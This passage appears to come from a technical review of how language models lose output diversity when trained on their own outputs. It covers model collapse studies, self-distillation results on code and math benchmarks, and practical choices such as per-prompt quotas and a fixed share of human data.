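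*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar difference in wording. With Qwen3-4B, self-distillation over the full response generally produced more repetitive samples than GRPO on five tasks. A variant that distills only selected parts of the response kept more variety. Both papers compare self-distillation with reinforcement learning, so their results do not show how much variety either method removed from the starting model.

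### Recursive training without a correctness check

Separate research covers loops in which outputs aren't checked, mostly the case of future models training on web pages written by earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *The Curse of Recursion*. They trained successive models on their predecessors' output and described the resulting loss of rare content and growing error as model collapse.

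Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the result depends on replacing the old data in each generation. Adding new synthetic text to the original human text can avoid collapse. The table of three answers shows why this helps. If half of each round's data come from the original distribution and half from the model at temperature 0.7, the probabilities settle near 0.70, 0.23 and 0.06. The rarest answer can't fall below 0.05, because the original data alone supply that much.

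As synthetic data accumulate, the share of human data shrinks, so the protection it provides weakens over time. *Learning by Surprise* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) summarizes one study in which human data delayed collapse but did not prevent it, and another in which only a dataset that kept growing preserved diversity, for up to 50 generations.

Gambetta and colleagues compared training on model-generated text with training on human text. They gave Llama2-7B the first 64 tokens of each of 1,000 human documents, had it write up to 64 more, and fine-tuned it on the results for five epochs. They repeated this ten times, continuing from the latest model each time. They also trained a control model on 1,000 human documents per round.

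Training on AI-written text from all three sources lowered the normalized word entropy of the model's documents by about 7.5%, while training on human text did not lower it. Accuracy at choosing a sensible ending for a passage fell by about 23% with AI-written text and much less with human text. By the tenth round, the model often repeated one clause until it reached its length limit.

The comparison exaggerates how harmful AI authorship is by itself. The AI text was generated at temperature 0.6, with a top-p of 0.9 and a limit of 50 candidate tokens, so sampling sharpened the distribution in every round before training began. The human text was not restricted in this way. The researchers' entropy measure captures repetition within a document, so it cannot show whether repeated responses to one prompt became more alike.

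Another experiment suggests that predictable training text is part of the cause. Gambetta and colleagues sorted 10,000 human-written documents and 10,000 AI-written ones by perplexity, divided each set into ten groups and fine-tuned a fresh copy of Llama2-7B on each group. The text with the lowest perplexity, which the model could already predict best, concentrated its next-token probabilities most, whether people or AI had written it. AI-written text concentrated them more overall.

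In each round, they then selected the 1,000 documents with the highest perplexity. This kept the output about as varied as training on random human text did. But nearly all the selected documents were human-written, so the method worked largely by finding the human data in the pool. In a loop that contains only a model's own outputs, high perplexity could also be a sign of errors.

### Loops that kept their variety

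In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) report a clear counterexample that uses no correctness check. They sampled one solution from a model for each of about 10,000 programming problems, removed only empty or one-line responses, and ran ordinary SFT on the rest. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@1 rose from 42.4% to 55.3% and its pass@5 from 53.5% to 71.6%. On the hardest problems, pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. The original model's pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5% across the temperatures tested.

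Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to sampling at a raised temperature while excluding unlikely tokens. Suppose three good next tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and 100 errors share the remaining 0.1 equally. Sampling at temperature 2 from only the top three tokens changes their probabilities to 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. If only one token is right, with a probability of 0.90, and 100 errors share the rest equally, the same settings raise its probability to about 0.94. Training on such samples teaches the model to avoid errors and to choose more evenly between good options.

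Training improved the model even when most of the samples contained no usable code. At temperature 2 with no cutoff, about 62% of the samples had none, but training on the samples raised pass@1 to 48.1% and pass@5 to 64.0%.

The evidence for diversity is indirect, since pass@5 does not count different solutions. Pass@5 also rose less than pass@1 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. The experiments covered only one round, so they do not show whether the benefit would continue over repeated rounds.

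Rath and colleagues sampled eight responses per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter model at temperature 1, then trained it on only the shortest correct one. Token entropy, answer entropy and the number of different answers per problem rose in all three runs. But pass@1 fell by 1 to 2 points on GSM8K, and a less accurate model naturally gives more kinds of wrong answer. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the model scored about 3 points lower than before training at pass@1, pass@2 and pass@4, so the rise in measured diversity didn't mean it could solve more problems.

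Some methods preserve variety by changing the training loop. In *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), the diversity of responses to MATH problems dropped considerably when a single model trained on its own outputs, but held steady or rose when several copies specialized on different data. *DIVE* (2025) compared a plain loop with one that selects for diversity. The loop that selected for diversity produced more varied outputs in every round by all six measures, and the gap grew over time.

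Continued gains in accuracy are weaker evidence that a model's outputs remain varied. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), three rounds of training on programs that passed a strict execution test kept improving results on unfamiliar tasks. This shows that such a test can prevent an early plateau, but not that the model still writes several kinds of program.

### Choices that slow the loss

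**A quota per prompt**, such as at most four correct responses, prevents easy prompts from filling the dataset. Choosing the four at random, or for their differences in method, avoids the bias toward one kind of answer that comes from always taking the shortest or highest-scoring ones. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) still improved its models with a quota of one new response per question and a completely new dataset each round. But a quota of one maximizes the variety lost by chance, so it suits tasks where only accuracy matters.

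**Hard prompts need more samples.** A team needs about seven samples on average to collect four correct responses to a prompt with a 60% success rate, and about 80 if the rate is 5%. It can stop sampling each prompt once it has four correct responses and use the rest of its sampling budget on prompts that have fewer. If a prompt yields no correct responses after a reasonable number of attempts, giving the model the first step of a known solution may help more than drawing another hundred samples. Sampling at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, avoids sharpening the model's output distribution in every round.

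**Restarting from the base model** for each round of fine-tuning prevents overfitting in one round from carrying directly into the next, which is why Ding and colleagues did it. It does not restore responses that the latest model no longer samples, because the new dataset lacks them too, so it would change nothing in the three-answer example. Drawing some responses from earlier checkpoints can recover part of what was lost.

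Human responses should make up a fixed share of the training data in every round, even as the synthetic data grow, so that the rare answers they contain stay above a minimum frequency. Responses from a different model can also help if its common answers differ from those of the model being trained. Outside responses should go first to prompts for which the loop kept no outputs, since even one outside solution gives the next model an example it could not have gotten from its own samples.
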